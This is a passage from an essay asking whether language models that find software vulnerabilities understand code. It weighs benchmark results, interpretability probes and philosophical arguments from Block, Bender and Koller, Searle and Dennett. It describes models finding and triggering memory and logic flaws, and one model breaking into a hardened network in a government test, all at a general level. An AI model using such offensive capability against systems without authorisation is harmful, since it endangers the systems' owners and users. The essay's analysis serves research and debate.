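Cichoń and Dmitruk mention a much better result, 64% on PrimeVul's pairs, from a multi-agent system that first wrote down how the code should behave and then checked the code against that description. This fits Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 caught almost twice as many logic bugs when it had the rule they broke. A model with a rule to check the code against can do more than judge whether the code looks dangerous.

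### Small models on Mythos Preview's flaws

If recognizing a flaw requires only matching familiar patterns, cheap models should be able to do it too. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), Stanislav Fort reported testing this on two flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Fort is a founder of AISLE, the security start-up whose article LWN's commenters argued about. He gave eight cheap models, most of them free to download, the function that contained each flaw and asked them to assess it. He did not test the FFmpeg flaw.

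One of the flaws was in FreeBSD, another operating system. It was much like the flaw with the overlong name, because the program copied data from the network into a space that was too small. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time.

The other was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, where a missing check, the handling of a list and a number that wraps around are dangerous only in combination. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole combination, another model explained part of it, and the other six did neither. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code secure.

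These results fit the distinction between the accounts rather well. Every model recognized the textbook mistake, but most failed when they had to connect several facts about the program.

After Fort published the results, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

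The models' most common argument for flagging the repaired code was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length. Negative lengths cause real flaws in other programs, but FreeBSD stores this length in a form that can't be negative. The models applied a familiar argument without checking whether it held in this program.

In a third test, Fort used a short program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but isn't. The program builds a list of three items: a fixed word, the user's input and another fixed word. It deletes the first item and puts the last of the remaining two into a database command. The user's input never reaches the database, but only because the last item happens to be a fixed word.

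The program looks flawed, but following the list shows that it isn't. Many of the more than 25 models reported a flaw anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the list incorrectly and confidently stated that the program picked the user's input. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the tiny GPT-OSS-20b got it right. GPT-OSS-120b did not, although it had explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and by April 2026 Opus 4.6 had passed it. The program comes from a public collection of exercises, so some of the correct answers may have been recalled.

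Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so he has an interest in that conclusion. An LWN commenter objected that the small models did not have to find the right function in the full program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models received hints about what to look for. Fort acknowledges both points. One of his hints was to consider numbers that wrap around, which reveals a third of the OpenBSD flaw.

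### Wrong reasons and misleading names

A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Lu and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the real causes of 114 known flaws. When a model gave the right verdict, its explanation was wrong 30.3% of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called one function vulnerable, but blamed the wrong line and described the faulty line as good practice.

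Such a verdict probably comes from a general impression that the code looks risky. The other 70% of explanations named the right cause, which is harder to do by impression alone. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the explanations matched. People who checked a sample of its judgments disagreed with about 5%, so the 30% figure is probably close but not exact.

Another test is to change how a program looks without changing what it does. Ullah and colleagues found in 2023 that changing names or adding a few library functions could make even the best models answer wrongly in 17% to 26% of cases. Lu and colleagues took 100 short practice programs, renamed variables and added code that never runs. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on finding flaws and explaining them correctly. The average score fell from 53 to 27 after the changes, or from 62 to 48 when the models were told what kind of flaw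 to look for.

Those are large drops for changes that don't affect how the code runs. Part of the loss may have come from the models no longer being able to rely on recall, because the original programs come from a well-known public collection and the models may have seen them with the answers attached. The drop also varied a lot. With the hint, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 96 to 80, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly after detecting that someone had tampered with the code.

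*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests more directly whether models can work out what a program does when it runs. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the original programs, but about 76% of the time after the researchers renamed the variables or rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. Most of the other models lost much less accuracy, and the other leading model also lost less than GPT-5.2.

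The fall shows that GPT-5.2 had relied on something besides the programs' logic, perhaps the names or a memory of the test. But it still got three quarters of the altered programs right, which neither the old names nor a memorized answer explains. The result is therefore evidence that the model both used shortcuts and traced the programs' logic.

People also rely on names when they read code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares how people and models cope with deliberately confusing code. Models trained to reason step by step had trouble with the same tasks that people found hard. Misleading names also led the models to make confident mistakes, as they do with people. The researchers attributed these mistakes to the names rather than to a failure to follow the code's structure. A programmer who sees a variable called "checked_length" may assume that somebody checked it,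 and nobody would conclude from this that programmers can't reason. Sensitivity to names is therefore evidence that models don't rely on reasoning alone, but it isn't evidence that they can't reason.

### How much pattern matching explains

Pattern matching, with a good test to check its guesses, could account for a large share of the thousands of vulnerabilities found. This is especially plausible for memory flaws, where a sanitizer filters out wrong guesses and running many copies of the agent makes up for a low success rate.

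Pattern matching explains other results poorly. Most of the small models could not put the parts of the OpenBSD flaw together even with hints. Recognizing familiar-looking code would not have been enough for Anthropic's logic bugs either, because Mythos 5 had to produce an input that made the flawed and repaired programs behave differently. The bugs were already known, so the model may have remembered some of them, but it would still have needed a working input.

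The best reading of this evidence is that the leading models reason about code, but unreliably, and judge it by its appearance more than a careful expert should. The controlled tests support this mostly for models from 2025 and early 2026. None of the paired or rewriting tests included Mythos Preview or its successors, which made many of the most impressive discoveries.

### Evidence from inside the models

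A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so some researchers examine the network itself, mainly with probes and ablations. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something, such as whether a function has a flaw, from the activity inside the network. In an ablation, researchers switch off part of the network and see what the model can no longer do.

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, used ablations and related methods on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with about two billion weights. They gave it 236 flawed and 236 harmless functions from PrimeVul and examined its attention heads, the components that select which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The heads that behaved most differently on the two groups focused more sharply on harmless code. Al Atiiq and colleagues call these heads "safety detectors"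 and suggest that they respond to things like length checks. In their view, the model calls code vulnerable when it finds no such signs.

That would be a sensible kind of pattern matching. Human reviewers also look for the check that ought to be there. Such pattern matching could also help explain why models flag harmless code, since a program may be safe for a reason the model doesn't recognize.

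The ablation results don't fit this explanation well. If the model reports a flaw when its safety detectors are inactive, switching one off should make it report more flaws. But when Al Atiiq and colleagues switched off one of their five top-ranked attention heads, the model missed 38% of the flaws it had caught before. Switching off 20 neurons, the network's smallest working parts, that were more active on flawed code made it miss about half of the flaws. Gemma-2-2b therefore seems to respond to signs of flaws as well as signs of safety, and the paper's main finding is too simple.

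The ablations also covered only functions that the model had classified correctly, so they show which parts of the model it needs when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds or whether it succeeds for a good reason. The flawed functions also set off several times as much activity as the harmless ones in most of the network, but that could be just because they were longer.

Cichoń and Dmitruk used probes on a wider range of models to identify which function in each pair had the flaw, and compared the probes' answers with the models' own. Because repairs usually add code, picking the shorter function is right 87.5% of the time. To remove that clue, they looked separately at 564 pairs of almost equal length. The typical probe was right for 78% of these pairs, compared with 64% for a method that only counts words and symbols. For the six models whose own answers they compared on the full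 set of pairs, those answers were right only 50% to 57% of the time, with ties counted as half.

So the networks contained information about the repair that their answers did not reflect. This is consistent with Opus 4.8's results, since it usually gave both versions the same verdict but was nearly always right when it gave different ones. However, on 125 pairs where the repair had removed code, the probes did little better than chance. They had mostly learned to recognize added code, such as a new check. Added code is a sign of a repair, but a network could detect it without working out what the check prevents.

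A probe shows that a model's internal activity contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the answer changes, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do. A probe can also find a pattern that the researchers' examples happen to share. Ablating part of a model shows that the part matters, but not what it computes. A part that responds to length checks might be following the program's logic or just recognizing a common phrase.

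Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for something closer to reasoning. They trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, each with examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but never the steps in between. A probe could still recover those steps from the model's internal activity, and it became more accurate as training went on. To check that the probe was not working out the steps itself, they repeated the test with different meanings for the commands, and the probe did worse.

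This result is better evidence of reasoning about code than a detector of length checks, because the robot's position halfway through a program is a fact about what the program does. It shows that a network can learn to represent such facts by predicting the next word. But steering a robot around a small grid is much simpler than decoding video, and the experiment did not involve security flaws. It also doesn't settle whether representing such facts amounts to understanding.

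All these experiments used far smaller models than the ones that found the vulnerabilities, because researchers can seldom look inside commercial models. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed generalized a result from one model to others without enough evidence. Some results do hold across models. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, probes worked about equally well in 67 models of different sizes, and the best small model did as well on the pairs as the best commercial one.

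A model's size and training mattered much more when a flaw involved several steps, as in OpenBSD, or an unwritten rule, as with Anthropic's logic bugs. Larger models may notice a missing check in much the same way as Gemma-2-2b, but studying Gemma-2-2b is a poor way to learn how Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw.

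## Whether finding flaws shows understanding

Researchers have seen little of what happens inside the leading models, so people who believe that these models understand code mostly argue from what the models can do. Their argument goes like this:

1. Language models find subtle, previously unknown flaws about as well as skilled people do.
2. Finding such flaws requires tracking what code does, as well as how it is written.
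3. Tracking what code does is understanding it.
4. So the models understand code.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The claim about skilled people is close to Anthropic's April 2026 statement, quoted in Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, that models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Nobody has tested this by having a representative group of professionals search the same code. But the argument doesn't require models to outperform most professionals. If only someone who follows the program could find the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, then a model that finds it has followed the program, however many other flaws it misses. Models have found some subtle flaws, so the dispute is about what finding them requires and whether that amounts to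 understanding.

### The fuzzer objection

Fuzzers also find flaws that everybody else has missed. Random characters were enough to crash many UNIX utilities in 1988. In 2026 the fuzzer Fuzzilli roughly tied with Google's language-model system on new code in Chrome, and nobody thinks Fuzzilli understands JavaScript. So finding an unknown flaw doesn't always require tracking what the code does.

Finding a flaw may still show understanding if trial and error would hardly ever reach it. Suppose the program that asks for a name copies its input only if the input starts with a particular four-byte code. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, so a fuzzer that tries 10,000 random inputs per second would need about five days, on average, to hit the right one. Someone who reads the source code can type it in on the first attempt. Some fuzzers get past a simple check like this by working on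 one byte at a time, but that doesn't help with every kind of condition. The fewer attempts a searcher needs, the less luck can explain the result, and the more the searcher must have known about the program.

Language models do fairly well by this measure. In Anthropic's logic-bug test, Mythos 5 found about half the bugs from the code alone, with at most 1,000 inputs per run, which is very few for a fuzzer.

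However, a model can also guess, by proposing possible flaws rather than inputs. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, and a sanitizer or a crash can filter out bad ideas as easily as bad inputs. A sceptic might therefore describe the system as a fuzzer that generates suspected flaws instead of random letters. Answering this objection means looking at what the models can do that a fuzzer can't.

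### Explaining, predicting, repairing and learning from a flaw

A fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, and a sanitizer identifies where the error occurred. Someone who understands the flaw should also be able to explain it, predict which input triggers it, fix it, and apply the lesson to other programs.

Models often explain flaws correctly. Mozilla's engineers could follow the reports on Firefox, and one cheap model explained the whole OpenBSD flaw when given the right function and some hints. But Lu and colleagues found that when models from 2025 or earlier correctly called code vulnerable, their explanations were wrong 30% of the time. An explanation is also more convincing if an agent writes it before running the program, because after a crash the sanitizer's report already contains much of the answer.

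Of the four abilities, predicting the input has the best evidence. It is harder to fake because running the program shows whether the prediction is right. Triggering the FFmpeg flaw required a video frame with tens of thousands of slices, which nobody would produce by accident. Team Atlanta's language-model system also triggered most of the Java flaws that a fuzzer had missed.

The evidence on repairs is more mixed. A repair has to remove the flaw and leave the rest of the program working. The systems in DARPA's contest repaired flaws without human help, but a patch can pass a test and still be a bad repair. For example, a patch that rejected every name would also stop the overflow. Models are also bad at recognizing repairs. Fort's small models usually still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, and even the much larger Opus 4.8 seldom judged both the flawed and the repaired version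 of a function correctly. Someone who understands why a length check makes a copy safe should notice when the check is there.

Big Sleep started from recent changes to SQLite and found a related mistake that was still in the code. A fuzzer can reuse old inputs but not the idea behind them. The small models tested on FreeBSD code, however, applied a lesson about negative lengths to a length that could never be negative. It is hard to tell from cases like these whether a model has learned from a flaw or recognized a familiar pattern. A better test would be to invent a kind of flaw that appears in no training text, explain it to a model once, and then ask the model to pick out real examples mixed with harmless code that looks similar.

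The leading models can therefore do several things that fuzzers can't, though not reliably. It is reasonable to accept that they had to track some of what the code does to find Anthropic's logic bugs and flaws like the one in OpenBSD, but not to assume the same about the many memory flaws that a sanitizer confirmed after a lot of guessing.

### Block's lookup table

Some philosophers would not be satisfied even if a model did all four things perfectly. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. To defend this view, Block describes a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. The machine could converse as well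 as a person by only looking up its replies.

The same trick would work for security research. A table could list every possible program up to a certain length, along with each program's flaws, the inputs that trigger them, an explanation and a repair. A machine with this table would beat every researcher, but hardly anyone would say it understood code.

Nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible texts. If each character can be any of 100 letters, digits and symbols, a text of 40 characters, about one line of code, can be written in 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, ways. That number is about as large as the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model can respond to far more programs than it has weights, so it can't have a separate answer stored for each. It has to use something more general, which might be a set of rough patterns or a way of working out what programs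 do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin considers the size of the lookup table irrelevant. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he argues that once we know an unintelligent system could behave correctly, it is an open question how large it has to be. He adds that language models prove it can be smaller than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is what people disagree about. Maudlin is right that behaviour can never logically guarantee intelligence, but it can still be good evidence, because nobody can make the systems that would fool us most completely.

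Block's machine also differs from Mythos Preview in that all its answers come from the people who filled in its table. Those people could not have copied the OpenBSD flaw from anyone, because no one was known to have found it. Mythos Preview therefore did some work that no person had already done. This rules out a table of human answers, but not a very good search.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues against Block that the problem with the machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, better behavioural tests might be enough to settle whether a model understands. Block's view would require examining the model's internal processes, which researchers have so far done mostly with small models.

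### The octopus and the Java programs

Even a model that really tracks what code does may not understand it, depending on what understanding is. An influential definition comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the observable part of language form, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

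M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things people intend to communicate, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with its intention. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish to have a window opened. Understanding an expression means working out the intention from it. A system that learns only by predicting text is trained on expressions without the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn which intention goes with which expression.

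"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

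The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies with something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it would have to connect her words with the sticks and the bear.

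In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael traces the background to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The story has since become a standard exercise for students, and *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) offers teaching materials about the counterarguments. One of these is that the story assumes its conclusion. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, makes this complaint and calls the octopus essentially a version of John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment.

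The complaint is partly fair, since the story simply states that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. But Bender also makes an argument about missing information. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) asks her audience to imagine trying to learn Thai with unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, after someone has removed every book with pictures or with words in another language. She says the only strategies that work bring in outside information, such as recognizing the translation of a book they already know.

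Bender and Koller also imagine training a language model on all the correct Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model sees only the source code, never what a program does when it runs. Somebody then gives it a program and asks for the output. They admit that this test is "ridiculous" and say that this is the point. The model fails because nothing in its training connected programs with their results.

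"Climbing towards NLU" defines meaning in Java as the relation between a program and a mathematical function, which assigns an output to every input. This definition doesn't involve consciousness or a wish to communicate. By this definition, understanding the program that asks for a name means knowing what it will do with each possible name, including one of 200 letters, which is also what someone needs to know to find the flaw.

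### Whether an agent meets their definition

Code on GitHub often comes with unit tests, small programs that specify what result other code should give for a certain input. When colleagues pointed this out, Bender and Koller agreed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developers first equipped it to identify and interpret the tests. The system would then have "partial grounding", a link to something beyond the text. They also said that their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on tasks other than predicting text.

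Post-training for the models of 2026 includes rewards for writing programs that pass tests. By tying rewards to test results, developers have supplied the kind of information that the octopus lacked. The claim that a model can't learn what Java programs do was about models trained differently.

The same exception applies to Jin and Rinard's experiment, in which a small model learned what robot-steering programs do by predicting text. The text included the programs' inputs and outputs, so the experiment doesn't refute the claim about a model that sees only source code.

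In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) still summarizes the octopus argument by saying that language models' only input is form. That description is fair for GPT-3, her example, but less fair for a model trained with rewards for writing programs that work.

An agent that searches for vulnerabilities can run programs while it works. This alone doesn't show that the model understands them, because a person who knows no Java can also run a Java program and read the result. The relevant evidence is how much the model can work out before a program runs. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted what most short programs do, but made more mistakes after researchers reworded them. By Bender and Koller's definition, then, it understood many of the programs and misunderstood others.

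Running programs also lets an agent test its ideas about them. If it expects a name of 200 letters to cause a crash and nothing happens, it can look for the check that it missed. The octopus had no means of "hypothesizing and testing" what A and B meant, as Bender and Koller put it. If it could order a catapult built, have coconuts thrown from it, and read how far each one went, it still wouldn't know what a coconut looks like, but it would soon know something about catapults.

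Salvaggio objects that a chatbot which looks up a train receives only more text. This objection is strong for trains, which are not made of text, but weaker for programs. A program that adds up invoices takes in numbers and puts out numbers, so a model that reads those numbers has access to the program's actual output. Bender and Koller accept that language can be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems.

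The best models therefore seem to meet that definition of understanding for a lot of code, though imperfectly. People misread programs too, so the standard can't require perfection.

### A processor, a room full of rules, and termites

This definition may be too broad. Given a program and its inputs, a laptop's processor produces the right output almost every time, but few people would say it understands the program.

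Searle makes a similar point about language with his Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a library of rules. The answers are so good that people outside think someone in the room speaks Chinese, but Searle says nothing in the room understands a word. Likewise, somebody with a good enough rule book could work through a Java program by hand and write down the right number without realizing that it was a customer's tax bill. If "tracking what code does" means only following rules in this way, it doesn't amount to understanding.

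A common reply is that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person would still not understand Chinese after memorizing all the rules. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, and finding new vulnerabilities will not end the argument, because Searle already grants that the room's answers are perfect.

But finding flaws usually takes more than carrying out instructions. A processor handles one name at a time, and it can overflow the same space a million times without representing the fact that every name over 64 letters will overflow it. A person looking for the flaw needs to know that general fact, and also what would change if the program checked the length first or if another part of it could call the copying code directly. This is closer to what a programming teacher means by saying that a student understands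 a program. The FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws both depended on facts of this kind, about inputs that no ordinary user would send.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who disagreed with Searle for decades, described much of nature as "competence without comprehension". Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan. An early computer did arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension consists of many smaller competences and comes in degrees. On his view, a fuzzer has very few of the abilities that make up understanding code, and a good language model has many more. Once we knew which of these abilities a system had, there would be nothing more to discover about whether it understands code.

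Searle would say that the list leaves out understanding itself. Evidence about vulnerabilities can make the list longer, but it can't show whether a list is enough. There is good reason to say that the leading models partly understand code in the sense teachers use the word, but no such reason to say that they consciously grasp it, even if they found every flaw in Linux.

### Code, language and intent

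Understanding code is also easier to define than understanding people. Bender and Koller note that programming languages are designed to be unambiguous, so a program's meaning depends much less on who wrote it and why. In conversation, people can agree on what a word means and still disagree about what the speaker has committed to by saying it. In an example from Bender's slides, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, and the other person says yes. When the first concludes that they should take the umbrella, the second objects that they never said so.

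A model can track a 64-byte buffer through a program without being able to follow a conversation, so finding memory flaws is very weak evidence about whether it understands language in general.

Finding logic flaws is slightly stronger evidence of understanding. To find one like the online shop's, a searcher has to infer what the owners wanted from the code or its accompanying documents. Mythos 5 found nearly all of Anthropic's logic bugs once the researchers told it which rule each program should follow. That suggests it could connect a description of how a program should behave with what the program did. Such a connection links words to something outside them, but only to programs, not to coconuts or bears.

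None of this shows that a model intends to communicate. A sanitizer's report of exactly where an error occurred is accurate and useful, but nobody supposes that the sanitizer wants to tell the developers something. The same could be true of a model that writes a ten-page report for Mozilla. Working out what a shop's owners intended is also different from having an intention of one's own.

In a debate with the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, Bender argued that a chatbot makes sense only because the people who talk to it make sense of it. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* reports that she called the claim that language models understand extraordinary, and said that getting text out of them really tests how closely they model their training data. Bubeck answered that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder."

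This worry is reasonable for conversation, where a generous reader can read wisdom into a vague reply. It applies much less to a vulnerability, because if a model supplies an input that crashes the browser, the crash doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. If nobody had reported the flaw, the model also couldn't have copied it from its training data. Bender's point does apply to the written explanation, since a developer who knows the code may fill in gaps without noticing. That is another reason to give working inputs more weight than fluent reports.

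Success with code may not carry over to other subjects either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some restricted areas and far below human ability in others. Vulnerability research could be one of the superhuman areas, because few other human activities have both an enormous amount of public text to learn from and, for memory flaws at least, a quick way to check an answer.

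### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (February 2026), argues that current language models already have general intelligence. This is a much bigger claim than that models understand code. The comment starts from a common definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do."

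According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California San Diego, the four researchers sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, the next includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. They believe the best models have reached the first two. In a separate experiment at the university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people.

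The four researchers reason from behaviour, as the argument about vulnerabilities does. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that with other people "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside anyone's head, and that AI deserves the same treatment. They also say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. An agent that can tell what a longer name would do to a program meets that standard, at least for that program. Ali Hasan, commenting on the Daily Nous post, points out that the standard conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room, which the researchers don't discuss.

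Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it biased to require human abilities that need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and finds the question more troublesome than their answer.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that showed people, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people. The paper also describes a study in which language models and human judges often gave news sources the same ratings, but the models were confident in cases where the people withheld judgment because the evidence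 was thin.

Similarly, a model can find the same vulnerability as a person but be much worse at judging how serious it is. Echo's models, for example, overrated the severity of many issues they found. Some of the critics' other points are now out of date. They wrote that models struggle with reasoning over long periods, but in AISI's test in late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network on every attempt, working for a median of 15 hours.

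Salvaggio objects to inferring understanding from behaviour at all. In Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, he writes that the AI industry no longer looks for signs of thought but "uses language to forge the evidence". Maudlin points out that we can normally recognize fruit in a shop at a glance, but would have to look more closely if we knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. Developers trained language models on human writing, so it is sensible to be suspicious when one sounds intelligent.

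This is a good reply to most of the conversational evidence in the Nature comment. A working demonstration of a flaw is harder to fake, because an input that crashes OpenBSD does crash it, whereas an imitation apple can't be eaten. But the crash proves only that the flaw is real, not that the model has the rest of human intelligence, so the thousands of flaws found since February strengthen the case for general intelligence in only one field.

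Bender answered the comment eight days after it appeared, on one slide of her lecture on dehumanization. She lists it as a new example of an argument that the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas made in a December 2021 blog post that compared language models with Deafblind people. Bender says he couldn't show that the models have inner lives and relationships, as people do. She concludes that the comparison doesn't make the models more human, and that it degrades disabled people by likening them to something that isn't human.

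She is presumably thinking of the comment's passage about the physicist Stephen Hawking. Chen and colleagues write that Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that this didn't make him less intelligent. They conclude that intelligence doesn't require the ability to move.

Bender's objection is moral and doesn't affect the evidence about what models can do. But her earlier work helps identify a weakness in the Hawking example. Hawking learned English as a child, among people and things, long before he lost his voice. His life shows that a person can keep thinking with very little movement, but not that anyone could learn what words mean from text alone, which Bender and Koller deny.

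Leon Bergen, who wrote the comment with three others, told Johnson, "We do not understand why we were successful." By "we" he meant the people who build these systems. This lack of understanding makes it harder to answer Block, who would want to know what goes on inside a system before calling its behaviour intelligent.

### Why the finds need not be hype

A sceptic can accept that finding subtle flaws requires understanding, but argue that because language models don't understand anything, they can't really have found such flaws and the announcements must be hype.

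This version assumes, like the argument for understanding, that finding subtle flaws requires understanding. It starts from the premise that language models don't understand code, whereas the argument for understanding starts from the flaws they find. Fuzzers are a problem for both arguments, because they have found real flaws for decades without understanding anything. Someone who is certain that language models don't understand code should conclude that finding these flaws takes less understanding than people thought.

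Bender and Koller considered what would follow if a translation system that had learned only from separate texts in two languages became as accurate as one trained on translations. One possible consequence, they wrote, was that accurate translation "does not actually require a system to understand" either language. They were prepared to accept that such a system performed well and conclude that its performance didn't show understanding.

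Mozilla and the maintainers of other projects have published hundreds of fixes for vulnerabilities that language models found, and a developer can confirm an overflow without taking a position on Searle's argument about whether programs understand.

Some people who use the word "hype" aren't making the backwards argument. In The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, Bruce Schneier says the fear around Mythos is mostly marketing because many smaller models are just as capable. If he is right, one company's advertising is misleading, but language models as a group are more impressive. The curl developers complain that most of the flaws they receive are minor. Ray and Guest, who are highly critical of the technology, say that whether the models work is the wrong question. All of these criticisms could be correct and the flaws could still be real.

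Whether people can use a model's output safely depends more on whether they can check it than on whether the model understands it. In her 2023 slides, Bender accepts that synthetic text could be appropriate if, among other things, people can vet it efficiently and thoroughly. She also wants fair working conditions and no stolen data, and she might well find that today's models don't meet those conditions. In medicine, she concluded, vetting takes so much time and expertise that the technology is almost never useful when the stakes are high.

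A sanitizer can do most of the vetting for memory flaws in seconds, so finding them is one of the best uses of language models so far, judged by how easily results can be vetted. Design flaws are harder to vet. If a model reports that customers of an online shop can see each other's invoices, somebody who knows the shop has to decide whether that is a mistake. Such decisions have already piled up quickly for the curl project.
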